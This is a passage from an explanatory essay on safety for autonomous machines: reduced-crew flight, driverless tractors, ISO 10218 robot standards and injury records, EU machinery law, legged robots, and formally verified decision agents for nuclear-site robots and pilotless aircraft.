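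EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit", with better monitoring and support, while two pilots are still on board. The study did more to confirm this change of plan than to cause it, since Goytia reported in January 2025, in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027. The new approach is sensible, because a drowsiness monitor that flies with ordinary crews for several years can be compared directly with a human colleague. If the monitor regularly detects trouble first, manufacturers will have a much better case for reduced crews.

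### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations raise the same problems during take-off and landing, when there is very little time to recover. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely.

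These figures probably overstate the difference. A lone pilot who blacked out briefly and then landed normally may not appear in the accident records, and the figures don't account for the number of flights of each kind. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses.

The researchers considered several replacements for the second pilot. A flight attendant who could fly would need regular practice. A person on the ground could assist one flight from start to finish, but this has no apparent benefit over putting that person in the cockpit. The ground operator could instead watch several flights and step in when needed, but this would require a secure and reliable link to the aircraft and someone who can go from boredom to an emergency in moments. The researchers said the effects of such a jump are not well understood.

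If automation replaces the second pilot, the aircraft must be able to fly and land by itself in case the remaining pilot collapses. That pilot would then mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions that nobody had foreseen. The argument that a person is needed to handle surprises therefore still applies to an aircraft that can fly itself. But the pilot may have had almost nothing to do for hours before a surprise occurs.

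Regulators already let some small aircraft fly commercially with one pilot, partly because fewer people would die in a crash. But the US regulator, the FAA, has recently become stricter even with business jets. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) describes a policy of 28 September that ends exemptions allowing one pilot to fly certain jets certified for two. The FAA found falsified records and training that broke the terms of the exemptions. It also estimated that, among Citations flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of those certified under the rules for small aircraft.

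The FAA's figure suggests that flying alone is more dangerous in an aircraft certified for two pilots, as today's airliners are, although poor training could explain part of the gap. Because both groups had one pilot, the figure doesn't measure how much a second pilot helps.

### The pilots' rules for AI

ECA and IFALPA would also restrict AI in aircraft that keep both pilots. They want AI systems to present only options, not a fixed outcome, and to show how each option was selected and the system's level of confidence. The pilot would decide which option to take, if any, and start the action. Pilots could also override any automation that relied on AI. The associations reject "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace, and they want AI to pass the same certification as other aircraft equipment.

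The associations link these demands to responsibility. They argue that if pilots remain accountable for a decision made with AI, they need a matching degree of control and understanding. This is fair, because nobody should be blamed for a decision they could neither understand nor stop. But regulators could also satisfy this principle by moving the responsibility to the airline or the manufacturer. The associations worry that sharing decisions with AI would blur who is liable, and that people might then protect themselves instead of choosing what is best for the flight.

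The options-only rule works best when there is time to think. A pilot choosing a diversion airport could use three suggestions with reasons, and such suggestions might have prevented the mistake in the A350 simulator. The rule would work poorly in a sudden loss of cabin pressure, when the pilot may pass out before choosing anything. Some aircraft already descend automatically in that situation. Such a system needn't use AI, so the rule might not apply to it, but it would be odd to allow or forbid the same life-saving action depending on the type of software. It would be better to base the rule on how much time the pilot has.

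The associations also call data from monitoring a pilot's body "deeply personal" and want participation to be voluntary. Many of the professionals in EASA's survey shared this concern. The concern is reasonable, but voluntary monitoring makes eMCO harder to achieve, since an aircraft can't detect incapacitation in a pilot who has refused to be monitored. Rutten and colleagues ruled out heart and brain sensors because they thought pilots wouldn't accept them.

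These disagreements may soon affect the rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency is moving towards regulations specific to aviation while developers demonstrate systems that help with cockpit decisions.

### Safety or jobs?

The unions may also be defending jobs, since airlines that need fewer pilots on each long-haul flight could employ fewer of them. The joint position paper includes a demand that companies compensate pilots collectively when they use pilots' data to build valuable systems.

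That interest doesn't make the safety arguments wrong, and the other side has interests too. In a statement republished in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the European Cockpit Association calls the push for smaller crews commercially driven. Both sides are probably right about each other's motives, so a more useful question is whether people with less at stake reach the same conclusions.

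The NLR researchers don't represent pilots, but their list of hazards is close to the pilot unions' own. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), a commentary by aviation medicine specialists, also treats the two-pilot cockpit as a main protection against risk. However, Ries Simons was a subcontractor on the EASA project, so the commentary is not a fully independent second opinion.

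The unions are less convincing about what would change their minds. Francis writes that ALPA and its partners will oppose reduced crews "in all forms, in all venues", a position that no evidence could change. Elsewhere in the same article, Francis objects to proposals that don't fully resolve gaps in safety, security, certification and accountability, an objection that a good enough aircraft could in principle meet.

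ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, credits the unions' campaign with stalling talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. The campaign has won support from 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators, who signed letters in favour of two-pilot crews. The letters show that the position is popular in Congress, but they are not evidence about safety.

### Driverless tractors in California

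California applies the same principle to machines that carry no passengers. It has kept its rule requiring an operator at the controls despite two petitions, so someone has to ride on a tractor even if it steers itself, which removes much of the saving in labour.

The case for removing a tractor driver is stronger than the case for removing a pilot. A driverless tractor can usually stop when something goes wrong, and it can't crush a driver if it rolls over. Manufacturers can also point out that cameras don't get tired, whereas a person riding on a self-steering tractor may become as bored as the lone pilots in the A320 simulator. Because the rule calls for only one operator, it doesn't provide the cross-check that makes two pilots so useful.

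Farmworkers still have good reasons to object. Removing the driver protects the driver, but people on foot nearby are the most exposed to a driverless tractor, and they didn't choose the machine and don't know what its cameras have detected. A driver can hear a shout, or remember that a colleague was kneeling behind a row of vines a minute ago. A farmer at home with a phone can't do either, and may not have a signal. Drivers may also lose their jobs, and they generally have less power to resist this than airline pilots do.

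Even so, the rule is blunt because it treats a tractor alone in a fenced field the same as one working a few yards from a picking crew. A narrower rule could let the first tractor run without a driver but require that someone who can stop the second tractor stays within sight of it. That person would still notice things the designers hadn't expected, and would share some of the risk.

To judge whether driverless tractors are safe enough, the board would need to know how often the cameras miss a person, and how many injuries occur per hour of work with and without a driver. Most of that evidence will have to come from places that already allow these tractors, because California's rule makes it difficult to collect in the state.

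## The case for confining the machine with engineered limits

California's tractor rule depends on a person noticing danger in time, but machinery safety engineers would rather not rely on that. In their view, a robot doesn't need to understand a rule against hitting people if a fence keeps them out of its reach, a sensor stops it before they get close, or its motors are too weak to hurt them.

Some countries build this preference into law. *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap, explains that Australian law puts engineering ahead of "administrative controls", which rely on how people behave. For example, a fence still protects workers at the end of a night shift, when they may be too tired to read or obey a warning sign.

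Engineered limits also make the machine much easier to check. Nobody can test everything a robot's planning software might do, but engineers can test a light curtain, which stops the machine when something breaks one of the beams across an opening. They can interrupt the beams ten thousand times and count the failures. If the curtain works, mistakes in the planning software won't injure anyone outside the fence. Where the risk is higher, safety standards call for duplicate controls that detect each other's faults, according to Devitt and colleagues.

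### The rules for factory robots

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with its tools, fences and sensors in a particular factory. In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 added methods for robots that share a space with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated it. Regulations and codes of practice often refer to ISO standards, though the standards themselves are not laws.

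In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter and found that the new one replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change matters because a slow, weak arm that is harmless with a padded gripper can be dangerous when it holds a knife. The integrator therefore has to assess the arm, the tool and the task together.

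The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and moves at no more than 250 mm per second. Anything heavier, stronger or faster is Class II, and its protective functions generally have to meet "performance level d", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The requirement for Class I is level b, which allows up to ten times as many.

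A million hours is about 114 years, so this is a strict requirement for any single robot. But a factory group with 1,000 robots running day and night could meet it and still have eight or nine dangerous failures a year. "Dangerous" here means that the protection wouldn't work if someone needed it. An injury would happen only if a person were also in the wrong place before anyone discovered the fault.

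The 2011 edition of the standard didn't mention hacking, the most common worry about workplace robots in Hexagon's survey. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires manufacturers and integrators to assess cyber threats, and requires manufacturers to add protections such as user authentication where a threat could affect safety. It also covers checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings that reveal whether someone has changed them. These requirements matter more as factories replace fences with software limits, which an intruder could change remotely.

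### How much distance a person needs

Engineers have two main ways to let people work near a moving robot without a fence. One keeps the people and the robot apart, and the other allows contact but limits its force. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that the first method, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before anyone can touch it. The controller brakes the robot when a person comes closer than a calculated minimum distance.

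That minimum has to allow for how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. It also has to allow for how far the robot travels, at full speed during the reaction time and then while slowing down. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists the remaining margins, which allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before it responds (the intrusion distance).

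In simplified form, the calculation is:

protective distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the figure engineers use when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. The robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The margins add up to 0.3 metres.

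| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | given | 0.15 |
| Margins | given | 0.30 |
| Protective distance | | 1.19 |

More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's own movement, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the robot stopped, and the two would collide. Like most engineered limits, this distance protects people who behave roughly as the designers expected.

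Slowing the robot greatly shortens the protective distance. If the same robot approaches at 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.61 metres. Factories often divide the floor into zones for this reason. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which the robot runs at full speed while people are far away, slows down when they enter a middle zone, and stops when they enter the nearest one.

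The formula gives a safe distance only if its inputs are accurate. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* works through an example for a UR10e, a widely used robot arm, and gets 0.236 metres before adding anything for the sensor. The example assumes the arm goes from 5 metres per second to a standstill in 0.1 seconds while travelling only 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly would travel 25 centimetres in that time, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres. An integrator who relied on the smaller figure would let people come much too close, even though the formula was right. It is safest to measure how the actual robot stops with its heaviest load and at its highest speed.

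### When contact is allowed

The second method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people as long as the contact is gentle enough. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish transient contact, in which the robot bumps into someone who can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps part of the person's body against something.

For a bump, the robot's speed matters most. A simple model treats the flesh as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision, which gives:

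maximum speed = maximum force ÷ √(effective mass × stiffness)

The effective mass combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part it hits. With invented figures of 280 newtons for the force limit, 2 kg for the effective mass and 40,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, the robot could move at up to about 1 metre per second. If a heavier load doubled the effective mass, the speed limit would fall to about 0.7 metres per second, so an arm that is safe when empty may be too fast when carrying something.

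A robot that traps a hand can keep pressing even if it slowed down before contact, so the controller has to limit the steady force and the worker needs a way to get free. Pressure matters as well as force. A push of 100 newtons exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a point of 0.1 square centimetres. Rounded edges and soft covers can therefore make contact much safer without any change to the software.

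The standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, taken from the pain-threshold tables in ISO/TS 15066. The tables are formally guidance, but the main text refers integrators to them. Integrators must now also measure contact forces and pressures in the finished application, and specifically assess any risk of contact with the face or head.

All this costs money, and Hartmann and colleagues expect that the extra measurement and paperwork could slow the adoption of collaborative applications where people and robots don't need to work together. They also think separation monitoring or a traditional fence will often remain the better choice for fast work. That seems reasonable, since a company that wants a fast, heavy robot beside its workers should have to explain why it can't use a fence.

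### What injury records show

The best evidence on deaths comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions. He identified 41 deaths in 26 years. Of these, 34 involved robots that were fixed in place, and 32 involved robots that made direct contact with the worker while moving under their own power.

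At least 24 of the workers died while somebody was maintaining the robot. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths specified the task, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. Fences and sensors are designed mainly to keep people away from a working robot, but somebody has to go in when it stops working properly. The danger is greatest if the robot has paused without losing power, because it may look switched off.

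Layne's figures can't tell us how often each safeguard failed. Only ten of the 41 descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain, and the rest may simply have left it out. The individual investigations that he summarises, some of which fall outside the period of his study, are more informative:

- In 1984 a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the robot arm struck him. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* adds that the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had taken a week of robotics training shortly before.
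- A robotic platform struck a worker after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor.
- An injection moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.
- A laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it.

In all these cases, the robot still had power. The missing safeguard was lockout, in which workers switch off the power and physically lock the switch so nobody can turn it back on. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work, and proper use of the guarded areas around robots.

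Lockout complicates the engineers' case because it is a rule about human behaviour, the kind of safeguard they least wanted to depend on, and it matters most in the situation where many of the deaths occur. A worker under pressure to restart production may skip it for a thirty-second job.

Engineers can narrow this gap. Opening a gate can cut the robot's power, and the 2025 edition covers interlocks that prevent a restart until someone deliberately resets the system. It also gives guidance on designing loading stations that give workers less opportunity to bypass the safeguards. These measures don't help much when a technician needs to see the robot move to find the fault. Engineers then usually limit the arm to 250 mm per second and give the technician a switch that stops the robot when released or squeezed too hard.

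Layne believes his search missed some deaths. An earlier NIOSH count found 61 in the slightly shorter period from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The definition of a robot may have differed between the two counts. US injury data had no separate code for robots, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that the data lack details of how incidents happened.

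Deaths were fairly steady, with 19 in the first half of Layne's study and 22 in the second. Over roughly the same period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed even part of that trend, deaths per robot probably fell. Better safeguards are a plausible reason, but newer robots may also need less maintenance, and nobody records the accidents that a fence prevents.

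Injuries are more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. In the United States, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analysed severe injury reports and concluded that designers should do more to prevent finger amputations and that guards need to detect individual limbs. A floor scanner that reliably detects a person standing beside a robot may miss a hand reaching in over the top.

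### Why fields are harder than factories

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't apply where the public has access, which makes the engineers' problem much easier. Farms often can't keep people out. A field may have a footpath through it, a broken fence, or a crew picking fruit at the other end.

Farm machinery has its own standard, ISO 18497. The 2024 edition covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machines, with separate parts on obstacle protection, operating zones, and verification. Obstacle protection serves the same purpose as a factory's sensors. An operating zone confines the machine as a factory fence would, but because it is only a boundary on a map, it can't keep people out.

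John Deere's driverless tractor relies mainly on its cameras for detection. At 3 metres per second, it would travel only 30 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds its software takes to sort the images, so image processing is unlikely to be the main problem.

The total distance is much larger. Suppose the whole system takes half a second to react, the tractor needs another 2 seconds and 3 metres to stop, and the margins come to 1 metre. In those 2.5 seconds, a person walking towards the tractor would cover 4 metres, and the tractor would travel 1.5 metres before it started braking. The cameras would therefore have to recognise the person at least 9.5 metres away. These figures are invented, but a heavy machine on loose soil needs far more space than a robot arm.

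Seeing someone at that distance can be difficult. Dust from dry soil hides people from cameras, and standing crops can hide someone who is crouching or lying down. Low sun, darkness and mud on the lens also make people harder to see. A tractor could stop whenever its camera is blocked, which would be safe, but it won't get much work done if it stops in every cloud of dust. Farmers would then press the manufacturer to make it stop less readily.

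A factory sensor also has a simpler task, because nothing should cross its line and it can stop the robot whenever anything does. In a field, leaves, birds and tall weeds cross the tractor's path all day, so the software has to distinguish the objects that matter. That usually requires a learned component, whose reliability is much harder to establish than a light curtain's. The engineered limit then depends on the kind of software that engineers hoped to avoid trusting.

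Injury data don't settle whether driverless tractors are safer. *REDECA*, a review of AI in occupational safety, reports that deaths in US agriculture from all causes, not just machines, fell from around 1,000 a year in the early 1990s to fewer than 600 in 2019. The review attributes the fall mainly to a decline in the number of farm workers, and the fatality rate hardly improved. Driverless tractors might likewise reduce deaths by taking people out of the field, without being any less dangerous to those who remain.

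### What European law will require

The EU is turning some of these principles into law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity as well as mechanical parts.

The regulation calls a machine "self-evolving" if its behaviour or logic can change, including through machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year so that authorities can check compliance. If a component uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale.

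An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless tractor, must either work in an enclosed and protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It must also have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it remotely. The law thus combines confinement with human control, though a remote supervisor has much less control than the driver California requires.

Machines that use AI for safety were also due to come under the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes this as one of the hardest issues in negotiations to simplify the Act. The European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery and other regulated products because they already had their own rules and a second set would add cost.

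The industry largely got what it wanted for machinery. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that manufacturers can rely on relevant AI Act standards in the meantime, and that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply.

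In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The confederation fears that the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like this. It also points out that following a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't contain.

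Its concern about the delay is fair, because the Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months before the Commission's deadline. Its concern about records is weaker, at least for systems covered by the duty to record safety decisions, although those records are kept for the authorities and not the worker's safety representative. Avoiding two overlapping assessments makes sense. Whether workers lose anything depends mostly on what the Commission writes, especially whether it keeps the AI Act's requirements on training data for these systems.

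### Unknown hazards and robots that fall over

Engineers can limit only the hazards they have thought of. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is meant to help them identify more. It expands the list of tasks an integrator must consider from 10 to 22 and requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, which might include a worker climbing on top of a robot to look for tools. Engineers will still miss some hazards, and a fence designed for one hazard may do nothing about another, such as a robot inside its cell assembling car brakes incorrectly.

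Most of these limits also depend on the machine having a safe state. Even a robot arm needs some engineering to have one. The 2025 edition requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails so that it doesn't drop onto someone.

A legged robot is different because it uses power to stay upright. If someone presses an emergency stop that simply cuts the power, the robot may fall on them. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could land on someone standing 1.7 metres away, which is beyond the 1.19 metres calculated for the robot arm. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, and limiting motor force would not make the impact gentle.

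The robot could crouch or sit before it loses power, but the emergency stop would then depend on working motors, sensors and balance software, some of which may be the reason someone pressed it. Designers could add a backup power supply and a separate controller for sitting down, or keep people further away. Four-legged robots are lower and usually steadier, so the problem is less severe for them, but they can still fall on stairs.

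Existing standards don't deal with this. A proposal for a new standard, published by MTA, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO is now developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots of this kind, whether they use legs or wheels. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. According to ISO, the document was still a committee draft in June 2026, and national experts had begun reviewing it.

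The draft won't cover every legged robot even when finished. It excludes nuclear environments, as ISO 10218 does, and robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. Spot's work at Sellafield therefore falls outside both standards, so the company has to decide for itself what should happen if the robot loses power on a staircase.

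## The case for autonomy that is proved to follow its rules

Engineered limits work best when stopping is the right response. A robot in a radioactive building sometimes has to do something harder, such as choose another route or drive back to the door, and a fence or bumper can't make that choice. The computer scientists Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Luckcuck and their colleagues would let a machine choose if the decision comes from a separate component whose rules people can read, and if engineers can prove that the component follows those rules.

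Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying autonomous systems* that engineers check what ordinary software does and when, but if software makes its own decisions, they also need to know why it chose one action over another. With a neural network, the reasons are often opaque. The researchers therefore give the important choices to a "rational agent", a program that has an explicit reason for each choice.

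### Why nuclear sites want robots

Britain is trying to clean up 17 old nuclear sites. Sellafield alone accounts for about 85% of the country's nuclear waste, according to *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025). The buildings need continued inspection but may be radioactive, contaminated or structurally unsound, and using a robot can keep workers out of danger.

Steering a robot such as Spot from a distance requires a reliable signal and occupies an operator during long, repetitive surveys. An autonomous robot could do more of this work, but Benjumea and colleagues say the use of robots at nuclear sites remains limited. They think the sector needs safety systems that engineers can verify and that don't depend on the robot's main software.

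Nuclear stores are fairly good places to attempt this. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, point out that an accident may be worse there than on a road, but the surroundings are much more constrained. A waste store has a map, a known set of hazards and few people in it, so engineers can list most of the situations a robot will face.

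### How the robot decides

Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide an autonomous machine into three layers: the hardware, the control software and, above both, an agent. Engineers test the hardware in the real world. They use mathematics and simulation to check the control software, which steers the machine along its route. The agent makes a few large choices, such as which room to inspect next.

The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. The control software might measure radiation many times a second, but it reports to the agent only whether the level has crossed a limit. This makes proof practical, because the agent has to handle a limited number of situations, whereas a moving robot has a practically endless range of possible positions and speeds.

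The agent's program consists mainly of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "store 4 is above the limit", and it may be false. A goal is something the agent is trying to achieve. Each plan specifies a goal or event, the beliefs that must be present or absent, and the steps to take.

The agent repeats a short cycle while it runs. It updates its beliefs from the sensors, picks a plan that fits its current goal and beliefs, and carries out the next step. An engineer can look up afterwards which belief led to which step.

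### Checking every path

Testing shows what the agent does in the situations the testers tried, while model checking covers every situation the program can reach, given a list of possible inputs. Where events could go either way, such as a sensor reporting high radiation or not, the checker follows both branches. It checks the rule at every step and, if it finds a violation, prints the sequence of events that led there.

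Many model checkers work on a simplified description of a program. The Manchester group's tool, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's actual code, which removes the risk that the description and the code differ. It also doesn't need a detailed model of the building, because the engineers list the messages the agent could receive and the tool tries them in every combination.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. If a robot visits 12 places and takes two readings for each, one from the corridor and one at the door, and each reading is either high or low, there are 2²⁴ possible patterns of readings, or nearly 17 million. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion, and it limits what the checker can handle, even though the checker can skip situations it has already examined.

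*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from earlier work by some of the same researchers. One tool couldn't check a rover's route planner on grids larger than four by four, so they switched to a method that proved the result for a grid of any size, but they had to apply it to a simplified version of the planner.

### A robot that must stay out of high radiation

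Luckcuck and colleagues simulated a four-wheeled rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store, where the radiation at each point is green, orange or red. The following example is a simpler, invented version. Its rule in words is:

*The robot never chooses to enter an area that it believes is above the radiation limit.*

Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

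□ ( A enter(x) → ¬B above_limit(x) )

The box means "always", A means "the robot takes this action", the arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not", and B means "the robot believes". The formula therefore means that whenever the robot enters area x, it does not believe that x is above the limit.

Here is a plan that looks as if it follows the rule:

```
Goal:  inspect(x)
If:    no belief above_limit(x)
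Do:    drive to the door of x
       enter x
       measure x
```

The model checker would find a path that breaks it:

1. The robot has no belief that store 4 is above the limit, so it picks the plan.
2. It drives to the door of store 4.
3. Its sensor detects high radiation through the doorway, and it adds the belief above_limit(4).
4. The next step of the plan is to enter, so it enters.

The plan checks the radiation only once, in the corridor. A tester could easily miss this, because the fault appears only when the reading changes at the door. If the reading is high from the start, the robot never picks the plan, and if it is never high, nothing goes wrong.

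The repair is to check again at the door:

```
Goal:  inspect(x)
If:    no belief above_limit(x)
Do:    drive to the door of x
       adopt the goal go_in(x)

Goal:  go_in(x)
If:    no belief above_limit(x)
Do:    enter x
       measure x

Goal:  go_in(x)
If:    belief above_limit(x)
Do:    report x
       return to the entrance
```

If the robot checks its beliefs and takes the next step before it reads its sensors again, no path now breaks the rule.

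Real programs contain faults like this. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a simulated satellite that had drifted off its path. If it received a message to move elsewhere while it was correcting the drift, it could try to go to two places at once. The researchers found the bug when they tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back on its path.

### Getting the rule right

The repaired robot still has a weakness, because the rule lets it enter an area that it knows nothing about. If the sensor sends no reading at all, the robot doesn't believe that the area is above the limit, so it may go in. A stricter rule would require a positive belief that the area is safe:

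□ ( A enter(x) → B below_limit(x) )

The repaired plans fail this rule, and the engineer would have to change the plans' conditions from "no belief above_limit(x)" to "belief below_limit(x)". Luckcuck and colleagues take a similar precaution with the rover's radiation readings. Their runtime monitors treat any reading other than red, orange or green like red or orange.

A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies both rules, so engineers add a second kind of rule about what must eventually happen. In the simulated waste store, the rover must eventually either inspect every point or abandon the mission because of high radiation.

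Translating a rule from English into logic can also change it. Luckcuck and colleagues' written requirement is that the rover inspect each point unless the radiation there is red, but their formula for the agent requires the rover to return to the entrance for orange as well. Read literally, the formulas also conflict, because a rover that reaches an uninspected point with a red reading must both inspect the point and leave. A proof can show that a program matches its formula, but people still have to check that the formula expresses what they meant.

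They also have to decide what the robot should do about high radiation. In *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), a simulated rover that detects 250 units, an arbitrary figure, abandons its other tasks and drives to the entrance for decontamination. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) uses a similar rule. But in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a robot in its emergency mode stops where it is and waits for someone to recover it.

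Driving out protects the robot and saves someone a trip into the building, but it could spread contamination. Halting avoids that, but the robot keeps absorbing radiation. The 2025 design also has a "caution" mode, in which the robot continues more slowly, partly to limit its exposure. This seems backwards, since crossing a radioactive area at half speed takes twice as long and about doubles the dose. Engineers could prove that a robot follows any of these rules, whether or not the rule is a good one.

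### What the robot believes and what is true

The main limit of these proofs is that they only show that the robot follows its rules according to the information it has, which may be wrong. If the radiation sensor is broken and always reads low, the robot will drive into a dangerous area without breaking its rule.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that nobody can model the real world perfectly, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. But engineers can prove that the agent never chooses an action it believes is unsafe. The researchers compare this to how we judge people. We generally think someone has behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option.

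They also point out that aircraft certification usually relies on the assumption, rarely examined further, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can inspect all of an agent's possible decisions in advance, which nobody can do for a pilot, so on this narrow point the evidence for the agent is better than the evidence for the pilot it replaces.

Comparing robots with people helps more with assigning blame than with protecting workers. If a robot misreads its sensor and a worker receives a high dose, the harm is the same even if the robot's decision was correct given that reading. With rules this simple, wrong beliefs are probably also a larger danger than wrong decisions. If a sensor misses high radiation once in every 1,000 encounters, a robot with perfectly verified decisions will still enter a dangerous area about that often. The robot may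 also be wrong about where it is, since the navigation software in the simulated waste store works from an estimated position.

Engineers can narrow the gap by stating their assumptions. For example, if the sensor detects every level above the limit and the motors carry out every command, the repaired robot will actually stay out of areas where its sensor has detected too much radiation. They must then support those assumptions with other evidence, such as laboratory tests of the sensor. Luckcuck and colleagues build whole systems this way. Each part of the rover has a "contract" that specifies what it requires from the other parts and what it provides. The researchers combine these contracts to work out what the whole system will do.

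They also turn the contracts into runtime monitors. These can catch a part that breaks its contract, but a monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor as the robot will make the same mistake. A second sensor of a different type would help more.

### Pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Aviation has written rules for pilots, so researchers can check whether a machine would follow them. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote an agent to fly a simulated aircraft and checked it against 23 formal properties. Some came from Britain's Rules of the Air, and the others covered "airmanship", the good practice that experts expect of a competent pilot, such as checking the fuel before setting off.

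The agent takes the aircraft through 11 phases of flight, from waiting at the airport to taxiing in after landing. It regularly queries other software about fuel, weather, position, nearby aircraft and instructions from air traffic control. The rule that an aircraft may not taxi without permission becomes a requirement that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance.

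The researchers had to specify some requirements that are so obvious nobody would write them down for a human pilot. For example, the agent should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

A formula can leave out much of the rule it represents. The collision-avoidance rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to each turn right. Webster and colleagues translate this into a requirement that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase. The formula doesn't specify a turn or its direction. The researchers assume that the route planner will choose a suitable turn and that the flight controls will carry it out. They use the same formula for two other rules, including the duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, because this agent has no other way of responding. The formula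 also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted only after a collision would still satisfy it.

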